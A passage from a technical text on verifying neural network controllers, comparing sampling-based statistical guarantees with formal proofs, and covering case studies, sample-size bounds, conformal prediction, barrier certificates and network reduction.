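A counterexample is hard to check when the output barely crosses the limit, because different programs round numbers differently. In earlier rounds, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and the organisers could count both as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output satisfied its conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise a tool that had proved the property. A developer should treat a failing sample with the same care if it exceeds the safe range only in the last few digits.

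### A car controller that passed 1,000 simulations

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tested networks by both simulation and exhaustive analysis. The networks drive a car on a single-lane highway, choosing whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with physical motion.

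With one tool, Prebet and colleagues proved that a car that follows a certain rule never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The car has three possible actions. The rule always allows braking, and it allows the other two only if the car could still stop in time by braking at its next decision, even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible. A second tool, NCubeV, then finds every region of inputs where a network breaks this rule.

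The first network drove flawlessly in the simulator's default traffic. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions where the network broke the rule. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

Ordinary simulation could also have exposed this network's flaw if it had tested hard braking by the front car. Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 random starts with the front car braking hard and the controlled car's brakes at their weakest, and the network crashed in 996 of them. The default traffic model very rarely makes the front car brake hard, so the network had not learned to handle this, and testing with the same model did not reveal the problem.

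They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, on traffic where every car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. They also chose the starting states so that a crash was avoidable from 80% of them. This network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with the front car braking hard.

The exhaustive analysis took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions where the network broke the rule. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. Breaking the rule doesn't always cause a crash, because the car in front may not brake.

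A few of the crashes were partly artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps. In 181 default runs and 40 hard-braking runs, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop itself, which the proof rules out. The emergency-stop crashes disappeared with finer time steps, but the crashes that the network caused remained in almost all cases.

Both the random test and the simulations from the analysis included hard braking, so the difference this time was in the starting states. By the detection formula, if 0.3% of possible starts were dangerous, 1,000 random starts would have a 95% chance of including at least one, so dangerous starts were probably rarer than that in the random test. The 11,059 regions could still occupy a very small share of the input space, because the number of regions doesn't measure their size. The random test also used lighter traffic than usual to make suitable starts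 easier to generate, and this may have excluded some dangerous situations.

The 1.9 hours overstates what it takes to refute a network, because NCubeV was listing every violating region, and one would have been enough.

### An aircraft that passed nine simulations

Exhaustive analysis sometimes agrees with the simulations. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied the same camera-steered taxiing problem as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues. They simulated nine runs from different positions across the runway, and in all nine the aircraft stayed on the runway and moved towards the centre.

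The controller receives images of 128 pixels, which is far too many inputs for closed-loop verification to split into small boxes. Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate images of the runway from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining this network to the controller left only four inputs, but the guarantees cover only images that the second network can generate.

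They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position within the edges if its heading is reasonably close to straight. It also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of straight reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

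The cells that the analysis couldn't prove safe were near the edge of the runway, with the aircraft pointing outward. Because the method over-approximates, some of these cells may be safe, but in others a failure may be unavoidable. An aircraft one metre from the edge and heading 30 degrees outward at 5 m/s would cross it in 0.4 seconds if it didn't turn, and Katz and colleagues think there is probably too little time to change direction. The nine runs seem not to have included such starts, so they didn't reveal this limit, though a few extra simulations near the edges probably would have.

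### Rare violations and missing scenarios

Sampling easily finds violations that cover a sizeable share of the tested inputs, and a directed search can also find tiny ones if the output or robustness score gradually worsens as the inputs approach them. Both tend to miss narrow violations that lack this gradual change around them, and both always miss violations in situations that the simulator never generates.

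More samples help only with the narrow violations. Many more simulations of the first car network in default traffic would have taught a developer little, while two or three with an emergency stop would almost certainly have produced a crash, so it makes sense to widen the range of scenarios before adding samples. The smaller car network is a harder case because its test already included emergency stops, but the dangerous starting states were still too rare, or too far outside the sampled traffic, to appear in 1,000 runs.

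## What guarantee remains when sampling replaces proof

Clean samples don't prove a controller safe, but they limit how common violations can be. By the detection formula, N independent samples all miss a violation on a share p of the inputs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a developer who accepts a risk β of passing a controller this bad, (1 − p)ᴺ must be no more than β, which means

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p)

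Gupta and colleagues' range check uses 500 samples. If all 500 are clean, the share of violations is at most 0.6% at 95% confidence. To claim a share of at most 0.1% with a one-in-a-million risk of error, a developer needs 13,809 clean samples. Claiming a share of at most one in a billion at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion.

Raising confidence therefore takes fewer extra samples than showing a lower failure rate. Cutting β from 5% to one in a million multiplies N by less than five, but cutting p by a factor of ten multiplies N by ten. The bound needs no Lipschitz constant, so it also applies to spiking controllers.

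The 95% confidence level means that at most one in twenty controllers that fail on more than 0.6% of inputs would pass the test. It is not the probability that a controller that passes fails on 0.6% of inputs or fewer. If nearly all of a developer's candidates fail more often than that, most of those that pass will also exceed the 0.6% limit.

### Failure rates in aviation and road vehicles

US rules for large airliners require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024) interprets this as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. For road vehicles, the strictest level of the international standard ISO 26262 sets a target below 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware faults. Aviation regulators mostly address software errors by setting requirements for the development process. Both figures show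 how rare dangerous failures need to be, but neither is a pass mark for a neural network.

If each sample is one simulated flight hour, showing at 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a violation, or about 340,000 years of flight. Checking single commands is much faster. The cruise controller issues 36,000 commands an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁸ violations per hour allows a violation on about 3 in 10¹³ commands. Testing that limit takes about 10¹³ samples, or four months at a million samples a second.

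The computation is feasible, but the claim would be hard to defend because it depends on a sampling distribution that is accurate for situations that occur once in 10¹³ commands. Nobody has traffic data of that quality.

### Testing a learned predictive controller

A requirement on whole runs may allow a few failures. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of test on a network that controls a chemical reactor. The network imitates model predictive control, which chooses each command by predicting the plant's behaviour and solving an optimisation problem. The optimisation took 0.71 seconds on average, and the network took 0.003 seconds.

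Hertneck and colleagues designed the predictive controller to remain stable and within its limits even if every command is wrong by up to 0.0051. They then ran the network from random starting states and counted a run as a success if its commands stayed within 0.0051 of the controller's at every step. A failed run isn't necessarily unsafe, so the success rate may underestimate how often the network is safe.

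Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. With confidence 1 − δ,

true success rate ≥ observed rate − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

The observed success rate was 99.87% over 34,980 runs. The margin of error at 99% confidence is 0.87 percentage points, which puts the lower bound at the target success rate of 99%. The whole procedure, including training, took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer.

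Most of those runs were unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality uses the same margin whether the true rate is 50% or 99.9%, although rates near 100% vary much less from sample to sample. An exact calculation finds the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures in N runs would have probability β:

Σ C(N,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summed from i = 0 to k

With no failures, this is the same as the bound for clean samples. The reactor test had about 45 failures, so the exact calculation gives a success rate of at least 99.8%. A test of 1,000 runs with at most two failures would have been enough to show 99%. This would have saved considerable time, because each step of each run requires the slow optimisation for comparison.

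Other groups have used the same inequality. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) applies it to a robot arm, and *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) applies it to a power tool whose controller must issue a command every millisecond. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a group that struggled to pass the Hoeffding test at high probability levels, although their controller worked well in practice. The loose margin may partly explain this difficulty.

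### Fitting a range to the samples

So far the requirement was fixed before the test. A developer may instead want to know what range the outputs occupy, and the obvious estimate is the interval from the smallest sampled output to the largest. The scenario approach gives a guarantee for limits fitted to samples in this way. If the fit is a convex optimisation problem with n adjustable numbers, the probability ε that a new sample falls outside satisfies, with confidence 1 − β,

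Σ C(N,i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to n − 1

An interval has two adjustable numbers. When it is chosen from 500 samples, at most about 0.95% of new outputs fall outside it, at 95% confidence. The limit for an interval chosen in advance is lower, at 0.6%, because the same data isn't used to both choose and check it. A shape with ten adjustable numbers would raise the limit to 3.1%.

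Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around an existing prediction. Suppose a simulator predicts how the gap between two cars will change, and a developer has 500 recorded runs of the real car. The score for each run is the largest difference between the predicted and actual gap. To cover a share 1 − α of new runs, conformal prediction uses the score in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 99% coverage this is the 496th of the 500 scores. The prediction plus or minus that score is an estimate of the reachable set. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) uses this type of threshold to allow for errors in a learned model of the plant.

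The 99% is an average over the sets of 500 runs that the developer might have recorded. With one particular set, the margin may cover less, and at 95% confidence the share of new runs outside it could be as high as 1.8%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses a stricter guarantee that holds for the actual data with a stated confidence. The developer would use the second-largest score, which lowers the 1.8% limit to 0.95%.

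This is the same figure as for the fitted interval. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) shows that conformal prediction and the scenario approach can give matching guarantees and identical reachable sets. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee holds with a stated confidence, except on a small share of cases.

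Developers can easily misuse these methods when switching between them. Conformal prediction requires the developer to fix the error rate before seeing the data. Dietrich and colleagues show that a conformal guarantee based on the observed number of violations has to cover every number that could have occurred. For 500 samples with no violations, this raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 0.6% to 1.8%, so the direct test is better in that case.

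Verification can also use sampling for one part of a system and proof for the rest. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) concerns systems in which one network estimates the state from sensor data and another controls the plant. It uses conformal prediction to bound the estimation error, then computes reachable sets that allow for errors of that size. The guarantee is still probabilistic, but sampling is needed only for the perception network, which is the hardest part to describe mathematically.

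### A rare state can be far away

A set that misses only 0.6% of runs may still miss the worst ones by a wide margin, because these guarantees limit how often the state leaves the set but not how far outside it goes. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many samples are needed to locate the reachable set to within a distance r. It assumes that the starting set has no thin spikes, every part of that set has a reasonable chance of being sampled, and the plant's equations have a Lipschitz constant L.

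In the worst case, no method that relies on independent samples can succeed reliably with fewer than

(e^(LT) · R / r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

runs, where n is the number of state variables, T is the length of the run, R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and δ is the accepted risk of error.

With R/r = 10, LT = 1 and a 5% risk, four state variables require about 39,000 runs and twelve require 5 × 10¹³. Doubling the run length with four variables raises the number to 2 million. Choosing starting states adaptively to find the edges of the reachable set reduced the number of runs but didn't remove the growth with dimension.

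Sampling can therefore avoid exponential growth with dimension only if we accept a weaker guarantee. That guarantee may be enough if every violation is equally bad, but it is less useful if a rare run could end ten metres past a barrier instead of ten centimetres.

### Marking out safe regions with ε-ProVe

A single failure rate gives no indication of where the failures are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduce ε-ProVe, which divides a network's input space into boxes and labels them. For each box it does the following:

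1. Run the network on 3,500 random points in the box.
2. If every output is acceptable, mark the box as safe. If none is, mark it as unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half and test each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size ε.

If all n samples in a box pass, then at least a share R of the box is safe with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. When a search returns m boxes, the confidence that this holds for all of them is (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ, so each box needs more samples to keep the same overall confidence. With up to 10,000 boxes, 3,250 samples per box are enough to claim with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every box marked safe is safe.

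The table compares a reference value with the share of the input space that ε-ProVe marked as safe. The reference is an exact count for the small networks and an estimate from a million random samples for the others.

| Network | Inputs | Marked safe | Reference | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network A | 2 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Small test network B | 2 | 43.7% | 44.5% | 0.3 s |
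| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 61 s |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 27 s |

The exact counts took 234 and 196 minutes. Random sampling produced its estimates in 0.6 seconds, faster than ε-ProVe, but it did not locate the safe regions. A developer could use the locations of those regions to decide where to retrain the network.

Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe finds most of the safe area under certain conditions, but those conditions become very restrictive as the number of inputs grows. One is that εᵈ must be greater than 1 − R, where d is the number of inputs and each input runs from 0 to 1. With 22 inputs and R = 99.5%, ε would have to be at least 0.79, so even the smallest allowed box would span most of each input's range. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good coverage in the navigation test, which is an experimental result.

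For another navigation network and another ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe marked the entire input space as safe after testing a single box. The samples alone could not rule out violations on up to 0.5% of inputs. VeriNet, a formal verifier, then confirmed that there were none.

### Learned safety certificates without a solver

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that shows that a loop is safe. B is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and it can't rise fast enough during a run to reach the values it takes at unsafe states. Developers often train a neural network to serve as B and use a solver to check these conditions. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes approaches that use data instead of a solver, with guarantees based on the scenario approach, Lipschitz constants or the system's known structure.

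In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (2025), Rickard, Abate and Margellos train a certificate on sampled runs without a solver. Their training algorithm records which runs influenced the certificate. If a small subset of the runs would have produced the same certificate, the other runs act as a test that it passed. The bound on the probability that the certificate fails on a new run depends on the size of this subset and not on the number of state variables.

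The same runs can also test safety directly, without a certificate. The table compares the two approaches at 1,000 runs and 99.999% confidence. Its percentages are upper limits on the probability that a new run fails.

| System | With certificate | Time | Direct test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 state variables | 4.4% | 7,490 s | 1.1% | 6 s |
| 8 state variables | 1.9% | 0.3 s | 1.1% | 2.3 s |
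| 2 state variables, some runs unsafe | 38.7% | 32,360 s | 3.8% | 4.4 s |

The direct test gives a tighter limit in every case. In the last row, about 1.3% of runs were unsafe, so the certificate's limit is very loose. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is still valuable because engineers can use it to design a controller. If engineers only need to know how often the loop fails, there seems to be little reason to train a certificate.

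The paper also compares its method with an earlier one that uses Lipschitz constants to claim safety for every run. On a motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes. The new method needed 1,000 samples and less than a second, but left a 1% risk. With four state variables, the earlier method would have provided almost no confidence even with 10¹⁹ samples.

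Sampled runs can also miss violations between time steps. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025), by the same researchers, covers these gaps by making the condition on B's rise stricter by an amount proportional to the largest time step. That amount depends on Lipschitz constants for the plant and for the certificate's slope, so the developer again needs to know them.

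Several other groups replace or supplement solvers with statistics. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) argues that existing solvers and bounding methods are often too conservative, and uses conformal prediction to check learned safety functions on simple vehicle models. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses conformal prediction to estimate the error in a learned safety function, then shrinks the safe set until its states are safe with the chosen probability.

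*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) offers both formal bounds and a scenario-based method. It recommends the scenario-based method for systems with many state variables because that method scales better, even though it leaves a small chance of violation.

Formal methods are also getting faster, which weakens the case for giving up proof. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that its method is much faster than an SMT solver on identical networks and can handle much larger ones. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the formal bounds into training, so a certificate is valid as soon as training succeeds. A statistical method may outperform an SMT solver but not these newer formal methods.

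### Samples that don't match use

These probabilities refer to the distribution that produced the samples. If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a limit of 0.6% becomes 6%. Without some limit on this ratio, a test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

The toy controller fails on only 0.17% of uniformly sampled test inputs, but in all of those failures the gap is close to the radar's full range. If the radar reports its full range when it detects no car, the controller would break its limit constantly on an empty road.

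Feedback makes the sampled states more likely to differ from those the controller meets in operation, because its own commands affect which states come next. Sampling states directly from a box doesn't account for this, but simulating the closed loop from sampled starting states does, provided that the starting states, disturbances and plant model are realistic. The test also has to use the final controller, since retraining changes the states the controller visits.

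Conformal prediction normally assumes that the test data and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) points out that data from feedback loops often breaks this assumption. Conformal prediction can correct for a different distribution if the developer knows how much more or less likely each input has become. Adaptive versions adjust to changing data, but they only guarantee coverage averaged over a long period, so failures can still cluster at the worst moment.

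### Small probabilities add up

A failure rate per decision can sound low while the rate per run is high. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of failure and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 decisions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Decisions in a closed loop usually aren't independent, because one state leads to the next. Failures may then come in clusters, which makes the chance of at least one failure lower than 63%. Without assuming independence, a developer can only say that the chance of a failure during a run is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each decision.

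If we add up the risks of individual decisions, limiting the total to 1% over 1,000 decisions requires a rate of 0.001% per decision, which takes about 300,000 clean samples to establish at 95% confidence. Testing 299 complete runs instead takes almost the same number of network evaluations. Complete runs also account for feedback, so they are the better choice if simulating the plant doesn't take too long.

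### Reused samples and repeated tests

If a developer tunes a controller until it passes a particular set of samples, those samples can't support the guarantee, because the bound only applies to samples that weren't used for tuning. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) avoids this problem by building the certificate from one set of samples and deriving the guarantee from a separate one.

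Fresh samples don't fully solve the problem if the developer keeps trying new candidates. Gupta and colleagues ran the range check on 17 windows of the single pendulum. If each window had violated the range on 0.6% of inputs, the chance that at least one passed would have been 58%. Dividing the 5% risk by 17 restores the original guarantee for the whole search and raises the number of samples per window only from 500 to about 970. Their method didn't need this correction because it follows the samples with a formal proof.

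Hertneck and colleagues' procedure has a similar weakness. If a controller fails the statistical test, they add samples and test again, up to a set limit. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, but their formula allows the full 1% risk every time. Their reactor result is probably still sound, because the exact calculation leaves a large margin.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

These probabilities don't apply if an attacker can choose the controller's inputs. An attacker who can make the toy controller's radar read 0.999 causes a violation every time, however rare that reading is in ordinary traffic. The guarantee then has to cover every input the attacker could produce.

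### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Importance sampling draws more inputs from regions where failures seem likely, then weights each sample to correct for the oversampling. An input with density f(x) in use and g(x) in the test has weight f(x)/g(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing samples' weights divided by the total number of samples, N.

For the toy controller, suppose all the samples come from the top hundredth of the input range. About 16.5% of them fail, and weighting each sample by 0.01 gives the correct failure rate of 0.165%. Estimating this rate with a typical relative error of 10% takes about 500 samples instead of 60,000.

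The saving depends on sampling where the controller actually fails. If the controller also failed between 0.30 and 0.31, these samples would miss those failures, and the estimate would be about seven times too low. Drawing half of the samples from the original distribution provides some protection but reduces the saving.

In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict whether a system would reach an unsafe state. Unsafe examples were rare, so whenever they found one they generated more nearby for the training data. They still tested on uniform samples, because extra samples near known failures would have distorted the measured error rates.

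Multilevel splitting needs less advance knowledge of where failures are. It uses the runs' robustness scores to set a series of levels that approach failure. Each stage keeps the runs that reached the next level and generates new ones from them. If six levels each have a 10% chance of being reached from the one before, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, about 32,000 runs would estimate this probability with a typical relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million runs for plain sampling.

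Ideally, the runs at each stage are nearly independent and, as in a directed search, the score worsens gradually on the way to failure. Without that gradual change, the early stages may discard the few runs near a violation and concentrate on harmless ones. The final estimate can then be far too low, and the margin of error may also be small because it is calculated from the same runs.

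## When the cheap checks save time, and other ways to verify less

Sampling before a proof saves time only if the samples take less time than the solver runs they avoid. Let q be the share of candidate controllers that are bad, d the chance that the sampled check catches a bad one, s the time the check takes, and b the time the solver takes to refute a bad candidate. The check adds s for every candidate and avoids a solver run of length b with probability q·d, so it pays when

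q · d · b > s

The time g that the solver takes to prove a good candidate doesn't appear, because a good candidate passes the check and then needs the same proof it would need without one.

Suppose the check takes 1 second and catches 90% of bad candidates, while the solver takes 60 seconds to refute a bad candidate and 600 seconds to prove a good one. The table shows the expected time for a search that stops at the first good candidate.

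| Bad candidates before the good one | Solver only | Sampling first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 s | 601 s |
| 4 | 840 s | 629 s |
| 40 | 3,000 s | 881 s |
| 400 | 24,600 s | 3,401 s |

Sampling speeds up the search more when there are more bad candidates, but it can't make the search more than about 8.6 times as fast, because it misses a tenth of them and the solver still takes a minute on each one missed. With 40 bad candidates, the final proof takes two-thirds of the total time with sampling, and better sampling can't shorten the proof.

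Sampling rejected 23 of the 25 windows that reached Gupta and colleagues' range check, so q·d was 0.92. The check therefore saved time if the solver would have taken at least 9% longer than 500 runs of a small network.

Developers rarely know q and d in advance, so a reasonable precaution is to limit sampling to about 1% of the time a typical solver run takes. Sampling then can't slow the search by much more than 1%. For a one-minute run, the limit is 0.6 seconds, or 600,000 samples at a million per second.

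If two quick checks reject candidates independently, the one to run first is the one that takes less time per rejected candidate. Gupta and colleagues' accuracy check used ten times as many samples per window as their range check and rejected fewer windows. Running the range check first would have cut the number of spiking-network runs from 242,500 to at most 138,000. This reduction hardly matters for small networks, but it would if each sample were a slow simulation.

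### How long the solver takes on a bad controller

Of these numbers, b is the hardest to guess. It may be large, though people often expect it to be small because the solver only has to find one bad input. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked eight networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Proving two of them safe took 17 and 21 minutes. For the six unsafe networks, finding the first counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes, and in four cases it took longer than either proof. Their tool was listing every violating region, so a search for a single violation might have been quicker.

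If the solver has a time limit, b can be as large as that limit. A sampled check is especially useful then because it can replace an "unknown" with a refutation.

On the other hand, b may already be tiny if the verifier starts with its own attack. Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence in α,β-CROWN for control problems:

1. Run a gradient search from a large batch of starting points, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
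2. Compute bounds once for the whole input set, and stop if they prove the property.
3. Split the input set into smaller boxes and compute bounds on each. Repeat the search for counterexamples inside the boxes, where they may be easier to find.

Running a separate sampled check before a tool like this adds little. It helps more before a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi, which doesn't attack the network in this way.

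The chance of detection, d, can also be much lower than a developer expects. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin through random wind. It performed very well on average, but they proved by formal analysis that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because it couldn't handle some unlikely gusts. They say they found the problem only through verification.

### Training on counterexamples

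The largest number of bad candidates usually comes from training, because every intermediate version of a network is a candidate. Counterexample-guided training alternates between learning and checking. The network often learns a certificate along with the controller, such as a barrier certificate or a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number that falls as the system runs, until it settles at its target. The loop works as follows:

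1. Train the controller and certificate on a set of sampled states.
2. Attack the result with a gradient search for states that break the certificate's conditions.
3. If the attack finds any, add them to the training set and go back to step 1.
4. If it finds none, run the verifier. A counterexample from the verifier goes into the training set too, and a proof ends the loop.

With the times from the earlier example, 100 bad rounds followed by a good one would take 6,600 seconds if the verifier ran in every round. If an attack takes 1 second and catches 90% of bad rounds, the total falls to about 1,300 seconds, not counting training.

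However, d is unlikely to stay at 90%, because each round removes violations that the attack can find, and those that remain tend to be ones it misses. In this example, the attack is worth running while it catches more than about 2% of bad rounds. Below that rate, the verifier has to find the remaining violations.

A developer also has to decide how much the verifier should report when it does run. On the six unsafe collision-avoidance networks, listing every violating region took 3.7 to 5.5 hours and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. The full list gives the next round of training much more information than one counterexample, but computing it may waste time if retraining moves most of the violations.

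Li and colleagues note that counterexample-guided training typically needs a specially designed starting point, and that the final network may be hard to verify even if it meets the conditions.

### Zero training loss without a proof

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) shows how a network can fit every training point and still fail verification. In one example, a car moving at constant speed has to follow a straight line. Its state is its distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. It must stay within 5 units of the line and head within 90 degrees of the right direction. Zhao and colleagues jointly trained a controller with 5 hidden neurons and a barrier certificate B with 10.

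The training data was a grid of 256 by 256 states over the whole domain, with extra points from the starting and unsafe regions. The loss penalised every sampled point that broke the usual conditions on B for starting and unsafe states. Wherever B is zero, the loss also required B to decrease as the car moves.

Zhao and colleagues applied the last condition wherever B was within 0.01 of zero, because a grid point almost never has B exactly equal to zero. Training stopped when the loss reached zero, but the SMT solver iSAT3 failed to verify the result. They then required B to fall at a rate of at least 0.01, instead of just not rising, and trained again. This time verification succeeded.

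The first controller may have been safe despite the failure. To run faster, the verification replaced the certificate's activation functions with straight-line approximations plus error intervals, which may have made a valid certificate impossible to prove. The margin covers small violations between the grid points and leaves room for the solver's own approximation errors.

A margin of 0.01 wouldn't be enough for a proof by sampling alone. Some states are about 0.023 from the nearest grid point, so the proof would also have to show that the condition's value changes by less than about 0.4 per unit of distance. The solver made this step unnecessary.

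The table shows the margin on the rate of fall that they used for each verified controller, along with the training and verification times.

| System | State variables | Margin | Average training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a line | 2 | 0.01 | 26 s | 8 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.02 | 219 s | 15 s |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 0 | 219 s | 5 s |
| Bicycle | 3 | 0.35 | 766 s | 1,345 s |
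| Academic test system | 3 | 0.15 | 891 s | 6,071 s |

The oscillator needed no margin, so a margin of 0.01 isn't a general rule. Verification took much less time than training in systems with two state variables but more in systems with three, although the networks were the same size apart from the extra input. Avoiding unnecessary verification runs therefore mattered far more in the three-variable systems.

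A larger margin doesn't always help. How fast B falls depends on the system's speed as well as its direction, so a fast-moving system can meet a large margin while moving almost parallel to the boundary where B is zero. A small error in the solver's estimate of the boundary's direction could then make B appear to rise. For the systems with three state variables, Zhao and colleagues added a margin on the direction alone. In the bicycle example it was 0.35, which requires the system to move at least 110 degrees away from the direction in which B rises fastest. Motion at 90 degrees would be parallel to the boundary.

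### Training on certified bounds

Certified training avoids the gap between samples by training on boxes. It divides the allowed states into boxes and uses a verifier to compute a lower bound gᵢ on how comfortably the condition holds anywhere in box i. A negative bound means that the verifier can't prove the condition there. The loss is the average of

ReLU(−gᵢ)

over all the boxes. The bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so training can follow their gradient just as it follows the gradient of an output. If training can't raise the bound in some box above zero, the method splits that box and continues with the pieces.

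Zero loss means much more here than it did for the car, because if every bound is positive for the final weights, the bounds already prove the condition for every state in the boxes.

This kind of training can also favour networks that are easier to verify. Consider two ways to compute the same output for x from −1 to 1:

0.5·ReLU(x)  and  10.5·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x)

The true maximum is 0.5 for both. But if the second network has two separate neurons, one pass of linear bound propagation gives an upper bound of 0.5 for the first network and at best 5.25 for the second. The networks' outputs are identical, so samples can't distinguish them. Training only on samples therefore doesn't favor the first network, whereas certified training does.

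Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a model that was 5 times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training. In the earlier search with 40 bad candidates, a final proof 5 times as fast would reduce the total from 881 seconds to 401. Li and colleagues don't give training times for the comparison, so the overall saving is unclear. Computing one bound takes about as long as computing one gradient, but there can be many boxes.

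The two kinds of training work together. Li and colleagues suggest searching for counterexamples inside the boxes and adding a penalty for them to the certified loss.

### Verifying a smaller network

Sampling avoids solver runs on bad candidates, and a quick, imprecise proof can avoid them on good ones. The single bound calculation in α,β-CROWN's second stage is one such proof. If the quick proof takes time r and succeeds on a share a of good candidates, it saves time on average when (1 − q)·a·g exceeds r, where q is the share of bad candidates among those that passed sampling.

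Network reduction is another way to verify less. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) describes a method that removes neurons whose outputs barely vary over the inputs being checked. Suppose the next layer adds 2h₁ − 3h₂, where h₁ always lies between 0.98 and 1 and h₂ between 0.99 and 1. This sum always lies between −1.04 and −0.97, so the method deletes both neurons and adds that interval to the next layer's constant term.

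The reduced network over-approximates the original, so a safety proof for it also covers the original, but a failed proof is inconclusive. The method therefore starts with a very small network and adds neurons back until the proof succeeds or it has rebuilt the original network.

For one property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and average verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time for the reduction. The verifier split the input set into many boxes and used the same reduced network for all of them, which is sound because intervals that hold for the whole set also hold for every part of it.

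Reducing a network too far can make its output bounds too wide to prove anything. Ladner and Althoff say that an earlier method shrank these networks to 10 neurons but gave output bounds as wide as 10¹⁷. Their own method removes far more from image classifiers, where neighbouring pixels often have similar values. In one set of classifiers, it left about 10% of the neurons. Controllers are small to begin with and may have less to remove.

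In a closed loop, the inputs change at every control step, so a reduced network may soon stop being valid. Ladner and Althoff tested this on a quadrotor that settles at a fixed altitude. After 4 seconds, they enlarged the reachable set by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the controller for that set. The verifier could use the reduced controller in 60% of the remaining evaluations, and it switched back to the original whenever the reachable set left the enlarged set. The final reachable set was only slightly larger, but they don't report a time saving for this test.

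### Splitting where the bounds are loose

A verifier can also save work by choosing its splits well. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), interval arithmetic can prove the limit of 0.6 with five well-chosen pieces, but it needs 20 pieces of equal width.

With several inputs, the verifier also has to choose which one to split. α,β-CROWN's simplest rule is to halve the widest. Its other common rule uses the linear lower bound it has already computed, and halves the input with the largest value of

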